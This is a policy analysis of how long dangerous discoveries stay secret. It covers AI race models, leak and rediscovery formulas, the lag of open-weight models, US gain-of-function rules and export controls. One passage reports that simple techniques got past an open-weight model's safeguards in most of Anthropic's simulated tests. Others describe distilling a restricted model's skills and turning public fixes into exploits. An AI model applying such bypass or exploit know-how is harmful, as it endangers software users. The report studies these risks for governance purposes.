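Most of these models have two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models two, but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be racing too. The number of teams can greatly affect the risk. If no team knows its own or any other team's capability, enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 2, the formula in *Racing to the Precipice* gives no risk with two teams but a 60% risk with five. A bargain is also harder to enforce in a group. If the leader stops deliveries to one member of a ten-member consortium, any of the other eight could pass the material on.

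The players in the race models also know what they stand to gain and respond rationally. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a simplified race in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more in the short term, but accumulated a risk of up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants chose it more often when they fell behind and less often when they were ahead. This casts doubt on the idea that a competitor who learns it is behind will give up. However, the finding comes from exploratory analysis, and the risk fell only on the participant who took it, whereas a disaster in the race models harms everyone.

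Theft weakens the threat to stop sharing. In the example with the prize of 100, a rival that could steal half the future deliveries would lose only 6 by racing, instead of 12. If it were three steps behind, it would then race, because its expected gain of 10 would exceed that loss. Independent rediscovery would have the same effect.

Stafford and Trager also leave out third parties by counting only the two states' welfare. They acknowledge that, for the most dangerous technologies, a total ban on research might be better for humanity. In the invented case, the water utilities have no say in whether ten laboratories receive a method for attacking them.

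Sharing can also increase the number of parties able to cause a disaster. In a 2023 manuscript of their paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety affect the outcome as well as the winner's. Each state then has less reason to be careful, because the outcome also depends on the other. If both states' safety matters equally, neither state knows its own capability, and enmity is 0.9, each state's safety level can fall to 55% of what it would be if only the winner's safety mattered.

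### What happens to the incentive to discover

A member that must share every breakthrough may decide not to look for any. Suppose a discovery costs 10 million to make and is worth 30 million to a member that keeps it, but only 6 million to each of ten members that share it. The consortium would gain 50 million after costs, yet a member paying for the research alone would lose 4 million. This problem remains if a charter compels members to share results but leaves them to fund their research separately. Joint funding solves it, since each member would pay 1 million for something worth 6 million.

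In Gan's model, the weaker incentive is useful because it slows dangerous research. In a consortium, it could also discourage members from testing their own models for dangerous abilities if they had to share any findings with nine competitors.

Once a member has made the discovery, it gains an extra 24 million by hiding it. If the others have a 20% chance of finding out, the penalty must exceed 120 million to make sharing the better choice. Few members would agree to such a penalty in advance, particularly if the charter is unclear about which results are "significant".

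Members may find it easier to leave than to hide their discoveries. Ignoring research costs, membership costs a member 24 million for each discovery it makes and brings it 6 million for each discovery another member makes. A member is therefore better off outside if it makes more than a fifth of all the discoveries. Ten equally productive members would stay, but an unusually productive one would have reason to leave, which would make membership less valuable to the rest.

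A longer delay before sharing would reduce all these temptations by letting the finder profit from its lead. Stafford and Trager's bargain has this advantage because the leader shares only older discoveries. But a longer delay also means that one member alone holds a dangerous method for longer.

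## How long can a dangerous discovery be contained?

Withholding a dangerous method helps only while nobody else has it. Outsiders can steal it, hire someone who knows it, infer it from a product, train their own model on the outputs of a model that uses it, or discover it independently. A consortium can reduce the risk of theft and of staff taking the method elsewhere by telling fewer people, and it can limit inference and copying by not releasing the product. It can do very little about independent discovery, so the value of telling only a few people depends largely on how soon others would discover the method themselves.

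### Secrets that others stole or found

The first Soviet atomic bomb gives some idea of how much time theft can save. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949. The Soviet bomb closely followed an American design that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed to Soviet intelligence. Soviet scientists tested a design of their own in 1951, so the theft seems to have saved them about two years. This estimate is rough, because building the copy also taught them things they needed for the second bomb. The United States had expected its secret to last longer. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

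Staff can carry a method away without taking any documents. Britain banned skilled textile workers from emigrating, but Samuel Slater left in 1789 after memorizing how its spinning machines worked. By the end of 1790 he had copies running in Rhode Island.

Public-key cryptography was discovered in secret and then rediscovered by outsiders, with no known leak. It lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another soon afterwards. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the equivalent of Williamson's method in 1976, and three researchers at MIT found the equivalent of Cocks's in 1977. GCHQ did not reveal its part until 1997, 27 years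 after Ellis's result, but outsiders had found both methods within four years of Cocks's discovery.

### How often people find the same software flaw

Software flaws are more useful than two or three famous cases for estimating how long a discovery stays secret, because researchers have records of hundreds of flaws. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). The flaws were "zero-days", meaning no public fix existed. They stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average, although a quarter lasted less than about 18 months and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the collection. Flaws that the collection's owners had bought lasted only 1.4 years on average, perhaps because the seller still knew about the flaw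 and could sell it again.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rates of independent rediscovery than Ablon and Bogart did. It covered 2,679 records of serious flaws in widely used open-source software, 12.7% of which a second party independently reported. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for the Android operating system. The two studies differ most in the first three months, when Ablon and Bogart found a rate below 1% and *Taking Stock* found 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android.

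Ablon and Bogart measured how often a skilled group's private finds became public, while Herr and colleagues counted cases in which two parties reported the same flaw to its developer. The second method probably underestimates rediscovery, since people have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is out. Neither method detects a rival who finds a flaw and keeps it secret. Critics of government secrecy about flaws worry most about such rivals, as Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out. For the finder in the invented consortium, the higher rates are probably the better guide if many laboratories are experimenting with similar models and training, but the lower rates may be better if the finder's method depends on an unusual idea.

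### A simple model

Suppose others rediscover a secret at a steady rate of *r* times a year, and each of its *n* holders leaks it at a rate of *l* times a year. The chance that it survives for *t* years is then

exp(−(*r* + *n* × *l*) × *t*)

and its expected life is 1/(*r* + *n* × *l*) years. An *r* of 0.25 means one rediscovery every four years on average, which is close to what happened to Cocks's method. It also gives a 22% chance of rediscovery within a year, about the same as for Android's flaws. An *l* of 0.005 means that a holder leaks once in 200 years.

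If two people at each of the ten members know the finder's method, 20 people know it in total, but that rises to 400 if each member gives it to a team of forty. The results below are only illustrations.

| Rediscoveries a year (*r*) | Holders (*n*) | Expected life | Chance of lasting a month | Chance of lasting a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 | 2.9 years | 97% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 400 | 0.44 years | 83% | 11% |
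| 2 | 20 | 0.48 years | 84% | 12% |
| 2 | 400 | 0.25 years | 72% | 2% |

The smaller circle adds almost two and a half years to the secret's expected life when rediscovery is slow, but less than three months when it is fast. If rediscovery is fast and water utilities need a year to replace their equipment, the secret will probably get out first, however few people know it. If they need only a month, the smaller circle still cuts the chance of losing the secret too early from 28% to 16%.

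In this formula, leaks become the main danger once *n* exceeds *r*/*l*, which is 50 holders when *r* is 0.25 and 400 when *r* is 2.

The value of *l* for an AI laboratory is a guess. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the security of model weights and of "algorithmic secrets" as separate research questions, and the two probably leak at different rates. Someone who steals weights has to copy a very large file, but a training recipe may be short enough to remember.

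### AI systems as rediscoverers

An *r* of 2 would have been extraordinary for the flaws in either of the 2017 studies, but AI may have made it common for some kinds of discovery. In the open-source discussion that Lang joined, a Linux kernel maintainer said in April 2026 that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. In May, a developer of Samba, a file-sharing program, told the group that perhaps a third of its valid security reports arrived more than once. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, shares the doubts about embargoes that others raised in that discussion.

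An experiment by the security company Echo suggests the opposite. Echo had three AI models from different developers search the same code in three open-source projects. After removing duplicates and false alarms, it was left with 121 potential flaws. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 100 of these were found by only one model, 20 by two, and one by all three. So 17% were found by more than one model, which is not far from the rates for human researchers.

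The two kinds of evidence may differ partly because maintainers receive reports from far more than three searchers. They may also differ because people who use the same model tend to find the same flaws, while different models find different ones. If so, a secret could be fairly safe from a rival with a different model but very unsafe from anyone with the same one. In a consortium whose members all use one jointly developed model, *r* could be high from the start. Different models can still make the same discovery, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's separate findings about encryption show.

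A hint can raise *r* further. Semgrep's test in April 2026 suggested that telling a model a flaw exists is usually not enough for it to find the flaw. By September, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) had quoted a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned, before the public fix was available. This is one developer's experience with one flaw, but it makes Semgrep's result a weaker reason to think that announcing a secret's existence is safe.

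### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind proprietary ones, and the lag gives an estimate of how long a whole capability stays with the companies that reach it first. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares an open-weight model with the first publicly available proprietary model that matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index of general capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete.

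These figures may understate how far behind the open models are. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests whose data is private. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests.

The estimated gap is a little longer for hacking ability, which is closer to the finder's discovery. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that the gap has stayed about the same since then.

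If a secret lasted four months on average, the total rate in the model, *r* + *n* × *l*, would be 3 a year, so an *r* of 2 is plausible for general advances in AI. But the lags start when a company releases an AI model, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A particular method can also stay secret after the company loses its lead, because a rival may reach the same score in another way.

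### Copying a model from its outputs

Part of the catching up may come from distillation, which requires a stronger model's answers but not its weights or training recipe.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a comparison of two ways to train a medium-sized model. It trained one model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its much larger R1 model, and another of the same size by the trial-and-error method it had used to develop R1's reasoning. The first solved 73% of the problems from a difficult mathematics competition and the second solved 47%, so imitating a strong model was more effective than repeating the research on a smaller one. However, DeepSeek had full access to the model it was copying, while an outsider may see only finished answers.

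None of the estimates of the open-weight lag separates copying from independent research, but release dates put some limit on how much copying could have contributed. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 64 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.1, the first proprietary model with an equal score. Moonshot had little time to collect Fable's answers, train on them and prepare a release, so copying that one model is unlikely to explain most of Kimi's ability. The dates don't rule out that Moonshot could have learned from the outputs of earlier models.

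A lab that makes a dangerous discovery may not be able to contain it just by keeping the recipe secret. If the lab sells access to the altered model, customers can distill it by collecting examples of the dangerous skill and training another model on them. They can't do this if the model is unreleased.

### Where the model is too simple

The formula assumes that holders leak independently. If 400 people read the method on one server, a single break-in exposes it, so the server's security may matter more than the number of readers. One theft can also expose many secrets. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, including one that made the WannaCry worm possible. Herr and colleagues note that others had previously discovered only one of five serious flaws in the leak, so theft came before any known rediscovery of the other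 four.

The assumption that secrets come out at a steady rate is another simplification. At a constant rate, with an average life of 6.9 years, a quarter of the flaws Ablon and Bogart studied would have become public in two years, but that many were public in a year and a half. More than 60% of the second reports of Chrome and Android flaws came within a month of the first. This is partly because reports stop after a fix, but discoveries also cluster when a new tool or idea reaches several people at once. The Heartbleed flaw was in widely used encryption software for years before two groups found it within days of each other. A secret may therefore be at greatest risk just after its discovery, when the finder has had the least time to warn anyone.

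AI could also raise *r* while the discovery is still secret. With 20 holders and a constant *r* of 0.25, the finder's method has a 35% chance of staying secret for three years. If *r* starts at 0.25 and doubles every year, the chance falls to 6%. An agreement to contain a discovery for a fixed number of years would then need to be much shorter or include regular reviews.

The formula is too pessimistic because it treats every rediscovery as the end of the secret. A second finder may report the discovery to the government and keep it from everyone else, so that only one more laboratory knows. But a criminal who finds it may also keep quiet, and the original holders would still believe their containment was working.

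### Whether anyone uses the delay

Delaying the spread of a dangerous discovery mostly postpones the harm unless defenders use the time. Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted organisations used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Each flaw stays dangerous until users have installed the repair. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which has similar skills at building exploits. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its account of the timing agrees with the independent estimates of the lag.

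Publishing a fix can even lead to an attack. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but had not yet delivered to users. With $1,000 of computing, the model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. The Samba developer concluded from this sort of risk that, even if embargoes on disclosure are losing their value, it has become more important for everyone to install a fix at the same time.

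The people who must make the repairs have to be told about the danger, so more people will know the secret. Suppose the finder's method has 20 holders, an *r* of 0.25 and an expected life as a secret of 2.9 years. If the finder then explains it to 200 engineers at the water utilities, its expected life falls to about nine months, and the chance that it stays secret for the year they need for repairs falls from 70% to 26%. Telling them is still better than keeping the secret for longer if they would otherwise repair nothing.

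## How does biology decide which findings are too dangerous to publish?

A government that pays for research can stop a dangerous method from spreading by refusing to fund the experiment that would reveal it. The US government increasingly relies on this in biology. Under its 2012 policy, it mostly tried to manage risky experiments and, if necessary, persuade scientists to leave details out of their papers. Its current policy, from July 2026, bans federal money for the most dangerous experiments and offers journals little more than advice. Biologists have an extra reason to stop work early, because some of their discoveries are living organisms that can escape from a laboratory, but the current policy is also meant to prevent information hazards.

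### The 2012 test

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use* (2012) required federal departments to search their unclassified projects for dual-use research of concern (DURC). It defined DURC as life-science research likely to provide knowledge, products or technologies that somebody could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. This definition was adapted from that of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory panel.

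Applying such a definition takes judgement, so the policy first applied two simpler tests. A project had to involve one of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as anthrax, Ebola, plague, smallpox or highly pathogenic bird flu, and it had to produce, or seem likely to produce, one of seven effects. Four of these concern what the agent can do: cause more harm, resist treatment or escape detection, survive or spread more easily, and infect new hosts or tissues. Two concern its victims: their immunity or vaccines stop working, or they become more susceptible. The last is recreating a listed agent that is extinct or eradicated. There are only 105 combinations of agent and effect, which an official could check without much expertise.

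Suppose a university wanted federal money in 2012 to study how plague bacteria resist an antibiotic. Plague was on the list and resistance was among the effects, so the funding department had to decide whether the project counted as dual use research of concern (DURC). If so, the department weighed the risks against the benefits, including any risk from open access to the results, and wrote a risk mitigation plan with the university. The plan could change the experiment, tighten security or require tests of whether existing medicines still worked. It could also specify where and when the scientists would share their results, in how much detail and perhaps with how many people.

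The department could write these measures into a new grant. For a project already under way, it could try to amend the grant or ask the university to comply voluntarily. If these measures were not enough, the department could request a voluntary redaction, classify the research, or refuse or withdraw funding. The policy let it forbid publication only through classification or any conditions in the grant. Withdrawing funding would stop further experiments, but the scientists would still know what they had already found.

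### Bird flu and the problem of partial secrecy

These measures are weakest once an experiment has succeeded, as in the well-known H5N1 bird flu case, in which two independent teams made the virus transmissible among mammals. Letourneur, Binder and Dupont, who write about the governance of risky research in France, recall a wide public debate over whether the work was justified. *Dual Use Research of Concern* (Patterson, 2012) used H5N1 as a case study in presenting the new US policy to an association of research universities. Patterson was an official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research.

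Under the 2012 policy, a department would have had to review any proposal for such work. Bird flu was on the policy's list, and easier transmission and a wider range of hosts were among the seven effects it covered. But once the experiment was done, a review could no longer prevent the discovery by changing the design. If the method was too dangerous to publish, it could only be redacted or classified.

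An obvious compromise is to publish the conclusion and give the method only to vaccine developers and health agencies that have a use for it. The 2012 policy let a department request a redaction but included no procedure for sharing the missing passages. It appointed nobody to keep them, decide who needed them or bind the recipients to secrecy. Classification would provide for all three, but it would shut out foreign health officials and most academic scientists, who have no US security clearance. According to a footnote in the policy, restricting publication might also have consequences under export control law, so sending the missing passages to a laboratory abroad could require a licence.

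Secrecy is also hard to maintain because many people have a good claim to the details. Suppose 200 laboratories watch for dangerous changes in bird flu, and five people at each need to know what to look for. If each of those thousand people leaks once in 200 years, as in the earlier formula, the secret lasts about ten weeks on average, even with no independent rediscovery. Rediscovery was also a realistic prospect for H5N1, because two teams had already independently made the virus transmissible. Need-to-know restrictions work best when few people qualify, but almost any country at risk from a pandemic could argue that its scientists did.

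### How the rules changed

A companion policy in 2014 brought research institutions into the oversight system, and its notice in the Federal Register (2014) refers to a "shared duty" to prevent the misuse of science. In 2017 the government added guidance on reviewing work with potential pandemic pathogens, which gave a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) the job of examining the riskiest proposals. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments. According to the magazine, the panel should have reviewed experiments on SARS-like coronaviruses in Wuhan, but these never reached it. If so, a strict panel would not have helped, because it could review only what others referred to it.

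In May 2024 the U.S. government replaced all three documents with the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), which divided the research into two categories. Category 2 required special government oversight and covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) describes these as strains engineered to be more transmissible or lethal. According to West and Bohn (2025), in *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*, federal money could not pay for either category of work in seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

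Universities had a year to prepare for the 2024 policy, which was due to start on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ordered a pause in federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" research. NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* of 7 May that the order superseded its plans for the 2024 policy and that it would accept no new applications for such research. In its June *Implementation Update* (2025), NIH said it would terminate or suspend projects already under way.

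"Gain of function" is a broad term. The Congressional Research Service (2022) defines it as any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, and notes that such changes often occur naturally. The Center for Health Security adds that the term covers much research that is not high risk. The scope of the order therefore depended heavily on what officials considered "dangerous".

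### The policy of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) keeps the seven effects of 2012 almost word for word but replaces the list of agents with any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can cause harm. The government will not fund dangerous gain-of-function research, defined as research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of the effects and could have significant negative consequences for society. Research that might produce one of the effects is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which the government can fund after an outside review.

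The plague project would now go through more hands:

1. The lead scientist decides whether the project might count and signs a statement to that effect, having considered "informational" risks as well as biological ones.
2. If it might count, the scientist and a university committee of at least five qualified members analyse its risks and benefits before applying. A university official certifies that the application is truthful.
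3. If the agency is interested in funding the project, the scientist and the committee write a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan.
4. A single review body for the whole government, made up of officials and experts, makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. The agency then decides.
5. The committee checks the project at least once a year. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours.

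The mitigation plan must change the experiment so that it does not become dangerous gain-of-function research, whereas the 2012 version could make dual use research of concern (DURC) acceptable by managing its risks. The policy also defines the plan as "not a plan on how to allow" even potential dangerous gain-of-function research. This is hard to reconcile with the review procedure for deciding whether such research can go ahead.

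| | 2012 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | 15 on a list | Any harmful biological agent |
| First to screen | The funding department | The lead scientist |
| Who writes the mitigation plan | The department, with the institution or scientist | The scientist and the institution's committee |
| Outside review | None required | One review body for all agencies |
| Strongest measures | Classification or loss of funding | A ban on funding, and up to five years' exclusion for violations |
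| Publication | The plan can set content, timing and audience; the department can request redaction | Grant conditions can restrict information; journals receive advice |

The 2026 policy regulates publication indirectly and does not mention redaction. A mitigation plan can require scientists to warn a journal before they submit a paper, and it can restrict how they share information. Institutions must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. Journals only have to "consider" special procedures for such papers, and authors describe their precautions in a cover letter if the journal asks.

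The funding restrictions also leave a large gap for research that never involves a living organism. Purely computational research remains eligible for funding even if it designs new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The restrictions begin when somebody proposes to make the organism. That makes sense if the main danger is a laboratory accident, but less sense if it is misuse, because a design on a computer is easier to copy than a virus in a freezer. The White House has promised to convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI.

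### What applies in late 2026

The new policy has formally replaced those of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, but agencies first had to set up much of the system for applying it. The review body was due by 18 October 2026 and the agencies' guidance by 17 November, although the policy's introduction gives the agencies until mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps on hold every project already flagged as potentially dangerous until NIH has its own rules. NIH appears not to have issued them by early December, so the suspension that began in 2025 probably still applies to those projects.

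That suspension covers 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. Privately funded research is largely outside the policy. An institution that receives federal money must report its other dangerous projects every year. One that receives none can continue such projects, though this may hurt its chances of getting federal funding later. The government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all such work.

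### Before the experiment or before the paper

Early screening has an advantage because nobody yet knows the dangerous result. A funder can ask for a safer experiment that answers the same question, which Letourneur and colleagues regard as a benefit of screening at the funding stage. By the time a paper reaches a journal, the laboratory already has the result, so the journal can only consider what to do with it.

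Reviewing a finished paper also reveals its findings to editors, reviewers and perhaps an advisory panel. If one journal refuses the paper, its authors can submit it to another. If five journals decide independently and each has a 90% chance of refusing the paper, the chance that at least one will accept it is 41%.

But life-science experiments can produce results that a proposal did not anticipate, so the 2024 policy's principles call for evaluation throughout a project. Under the 2012 policy, departments were to report how many DURC projects they had identified from proposals and how many only from later progress reports. Comparing the two numbers is a good way to measure what early screening misses, at least among projects that departments eventually recognise as DURC.

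Early refusal can also prevent benefits that nobody foresaw. Letourneur and colleagues note that anthrax research from the 1990s proved useful during the 2001 anthrax attacks. They worry that heavy regulation will drive scientists out of sensitive fields, leaving governments without experts in a crisis. The American Society for Microbiology made a similar objection to the 2026 policy. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argues in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* for investing in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps detect, prevent and treat disease.

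Early screening also depends on the honesty of the scientist applying for funding. Under the 2026 policy, the review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declare that their work is not dangerous, so a false statement has at least a 75% chance of avoiding a random audit that year. The agency reads the statement too, but it may not know enough about the experiment to spot an omission.

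The 24-hour rule usefully links the two stages because a surprising result is reported before anyone has drafted a paper. The report goes to an authority, with no sharing among other laboratories. In the invented AI consortium, a similar rule would give the governing body 29 days to consider the finder's method before the charter's deadline for sending it to the other nine members. A ban on funding would be much less useful there because the finder needed only a few thousand dollars.

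### Lists and judgement

A list of agents lets scientists know in advance whether the rules apply to them, but its mistakes are easy to identify afterwards. The 2012 list contained no coronavirus, and a coronavirus later caused the COVID-19 pandemic. A list of known agents also could not have covered "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms, which could in theory threaten all life. The 2026 policy bans federal funding for creating them. Letourneur and colleagues conclude that lists will always lag behind technology, and prefer to judge each project in context.

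Officials made the opposite mistake when they suspended tuberculosis projects under the 2025 order. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. The bacterium was not on the 2012 list, so working with it would not have made any of these projects DURC. Under the same order, officials also suspended some antibody studies that had no direct connection with a pathogen. The 2026 policy largely repeats the order's wording.

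SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) noted that some critics of the new wording want stricter rules. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, said the policy could turn out too lax or too strict, according to an article carried by 虎嗅网. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

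The policy sorts experiments by how likely they are to produce a forbidden effect. An experiment with a "substantial risk" of the effect gets no funding, one where experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood" needs review, and one where it is "highly unlikely" needs no review. But the policy sets no numerical thresholds for these terms. If the result might be a pandemic, one reviewer could reasonably call a 5% chance substantial and deny the project funding, while another could call it non-trivial and let the project go to review. A university that could lose federal life-science funding for five years has good reason to assume the stricter reading.

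The 2012 and 2026 policies both combine lists with judgement. The 2012 policy required judgement once a project matched the list, and the 2026 policy still relies on a list of seven effects. In *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, Cobb (2026) describes a move from a list of pathogens to a "risk-based approach", which suggests a sharper contrast than there is. The important change is that scientists can no longer rule out review just by checking the name of the organism.

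Who makes the judgement also matters. Letourneur and colleagues favour committees of fellow scientists, who discuss each case and look for less risky alternatives. These committees know the subject and can follow a project as it develops, but their members may want the same kind of research to continue. The US review body is more independent, but it relies mostly on documents that the applicant helped to write.

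The 2012 list failed mainly because departments did not have to examine anything outside it. A list can trigger an automatic review of familiar dangers and still leave scientists and funders free to refer anything else that worries them. The coronavirus work would then have been reviewed if somebody had recognised the danger, without every tuberculosis laboratory having to prove that its work was safe.

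### The duty to share pathogens

While the US government was restricting experiments on pathogens, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) were negotiating a duty to share them. They adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but had not finished its annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Under the annex, countries would quickly share pathogens with pandemic potential and their genetic sequences. In return, they would get rapid and equitable access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments.

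The annex was still unfinished in November 2026. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the May 2027 World Health Assembly as the new target. After two weeks of talks in Geneva, Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on access and benefit sharing, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026).

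Negotiators have run into the same problem of definition as the Americans. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account for the advocacy group Third World Network, quotes a draft that covers any pathogen able to spread continuously among humans and cause a pandemic emergency. In September, delegates had not yet agreed whether to add a risk assessment or a list of examples, or whether to exclude influenza, which has a separate WHO framework. They were also discussing which laboratories and sequence databases would take part. That choice will affect containment, because a sequence in an open database is immediately available to everyone.

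The annex and the US policy mostly cover different things. Under the annex, a country that finds a new virus in a patient would share the sample and its sequence, which the US restrictions on experiments would not prevent. The two conflict when a laboratory abroad studies the sample and discovers which changes would make the virus more dangerous. Those changes may appear first in the country that supplied the sample, so it has a strong claim to know what to look for. But a description detailed enough for that purpose might also help someone make the dangerous version.

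The bargain in the annex does not clearly settle this, because WHO describes the benefits as products. A country could receive every vaccine and test it was due and still be refused the finding. It would have reason to object that it had supplied the material and taken the risk while foreign scientists decided what it could know. It might also hesitate to send the next sample, which could delay the warning that every other country depends on.

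A trusted laboratory could instead screen the country's sequences and report only whether any were worrying. Fewer people would then know the dangerous details. But the country would have to keep sending its data abroad and accept warnings that its own scientists could not check.

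## How do export controls limit what research partners may tell each other?

Export law covers information as well as goods, so a government can stop an experiment's result from reaching a foreign partner even if it didn't fund the experiment. In 2012, the Dutch government used export law to make one of the two bird flu teams get a licence before submitting its paper. US law goes further and also applies within the country, so two colleagues in the same laboratory may need a licence to discuss their work.

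### When a conversation is an export

The United States has two main sets of rules. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military items on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover items with both civil and military uses.

ITAR controls "technical data", which eCFR's *Technical data* defines as information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify a defence article, such as drawings, plans and instructions. The definition excludes principles commonly taught in universities, basic marketing information about what an item is for, and general descriptions of a system. The EAR control "technology", meaning information necessary to develop, produce or use a listed item. Both regimes therefore target methods. A notice that a model can break into water utilities would probably be too general to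 be controlled, but the recipe for training the model might well be covered.

Under US export controls, a conversation can count as an export. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001), a handout for US research universities, reproduces the EAR's then-current list of ways to release technology, which included letting a foreigner inspect equipment and "oral exchanges of information". According to Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies*, teaching a foreign national to design a defence article is covered by ITAR even if the teaching is only spoken.

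A video call with a partner in Munich can be an export, and so can a laboratory tour if the visitor can work out the design from what is on the bench. A shared folder on a US server is less clear. An export occurs when a foreign colleague opens a controlled file, but the Harvard Law Review notes that the Commerce Department has said potential access alone is not a release. A closed seminar can also be an export, but an open one usually is not, because the rules treat information given out freely at a public meeting as published.

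### A laboratory with several nationalities

Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export. Lawfare explains that the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), only the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence matters, while under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), every citizenship the person has ever held does.

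Suppose an engineer in a Boston laboratory wants to explain a controlled design to colleagues. If the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply, the engineer needs a licence for China but not for Germany or Canada.

| Colleague | Under the EAR | Under ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen with permanent US residence | No export | No export |
| German citizen on a work visa | Export to Germany, no licence needed | Licence needed |
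| Canadian citizen who used to be a Chinese citizen | Export to Canada, no licence needed | Export to Canada and China, so the State Department would normally refuse |
| Chinese citizen on a student visa | Export to China, licence needed | The State Department would normally refuse |

ITAR is so strict about the last two because China is under a US arms embargo. The engineer could discuss a published paper on the same subject with all four. A consortium that restricts findings by need-to-know would base access on what each person's work requires. Export law considers nationality first, even though the student may be the person who most needs the design.

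### The exclusion for open research

Universities can employ foreign scientists without constantly applying for licences because both regimes exclude published information and fundamental research. Under the EAR, the fundamental research exclusion covers results that scientists intend to publish, so they can discuss a result with foreign colleagues even before the paper appears. It does not cover controlled equipment or existing controlled technology that they use to get the result. The ITAR exclusion for fundamental research applies only to accredited US universities, so an AI company cannot rely on it.

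The policy dates from the Cold War. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson found that much US technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little. In 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and if national security required control of federally funded research, the government was to classify it. Agencies were to decide whether classification was needed before they awarded a grant.

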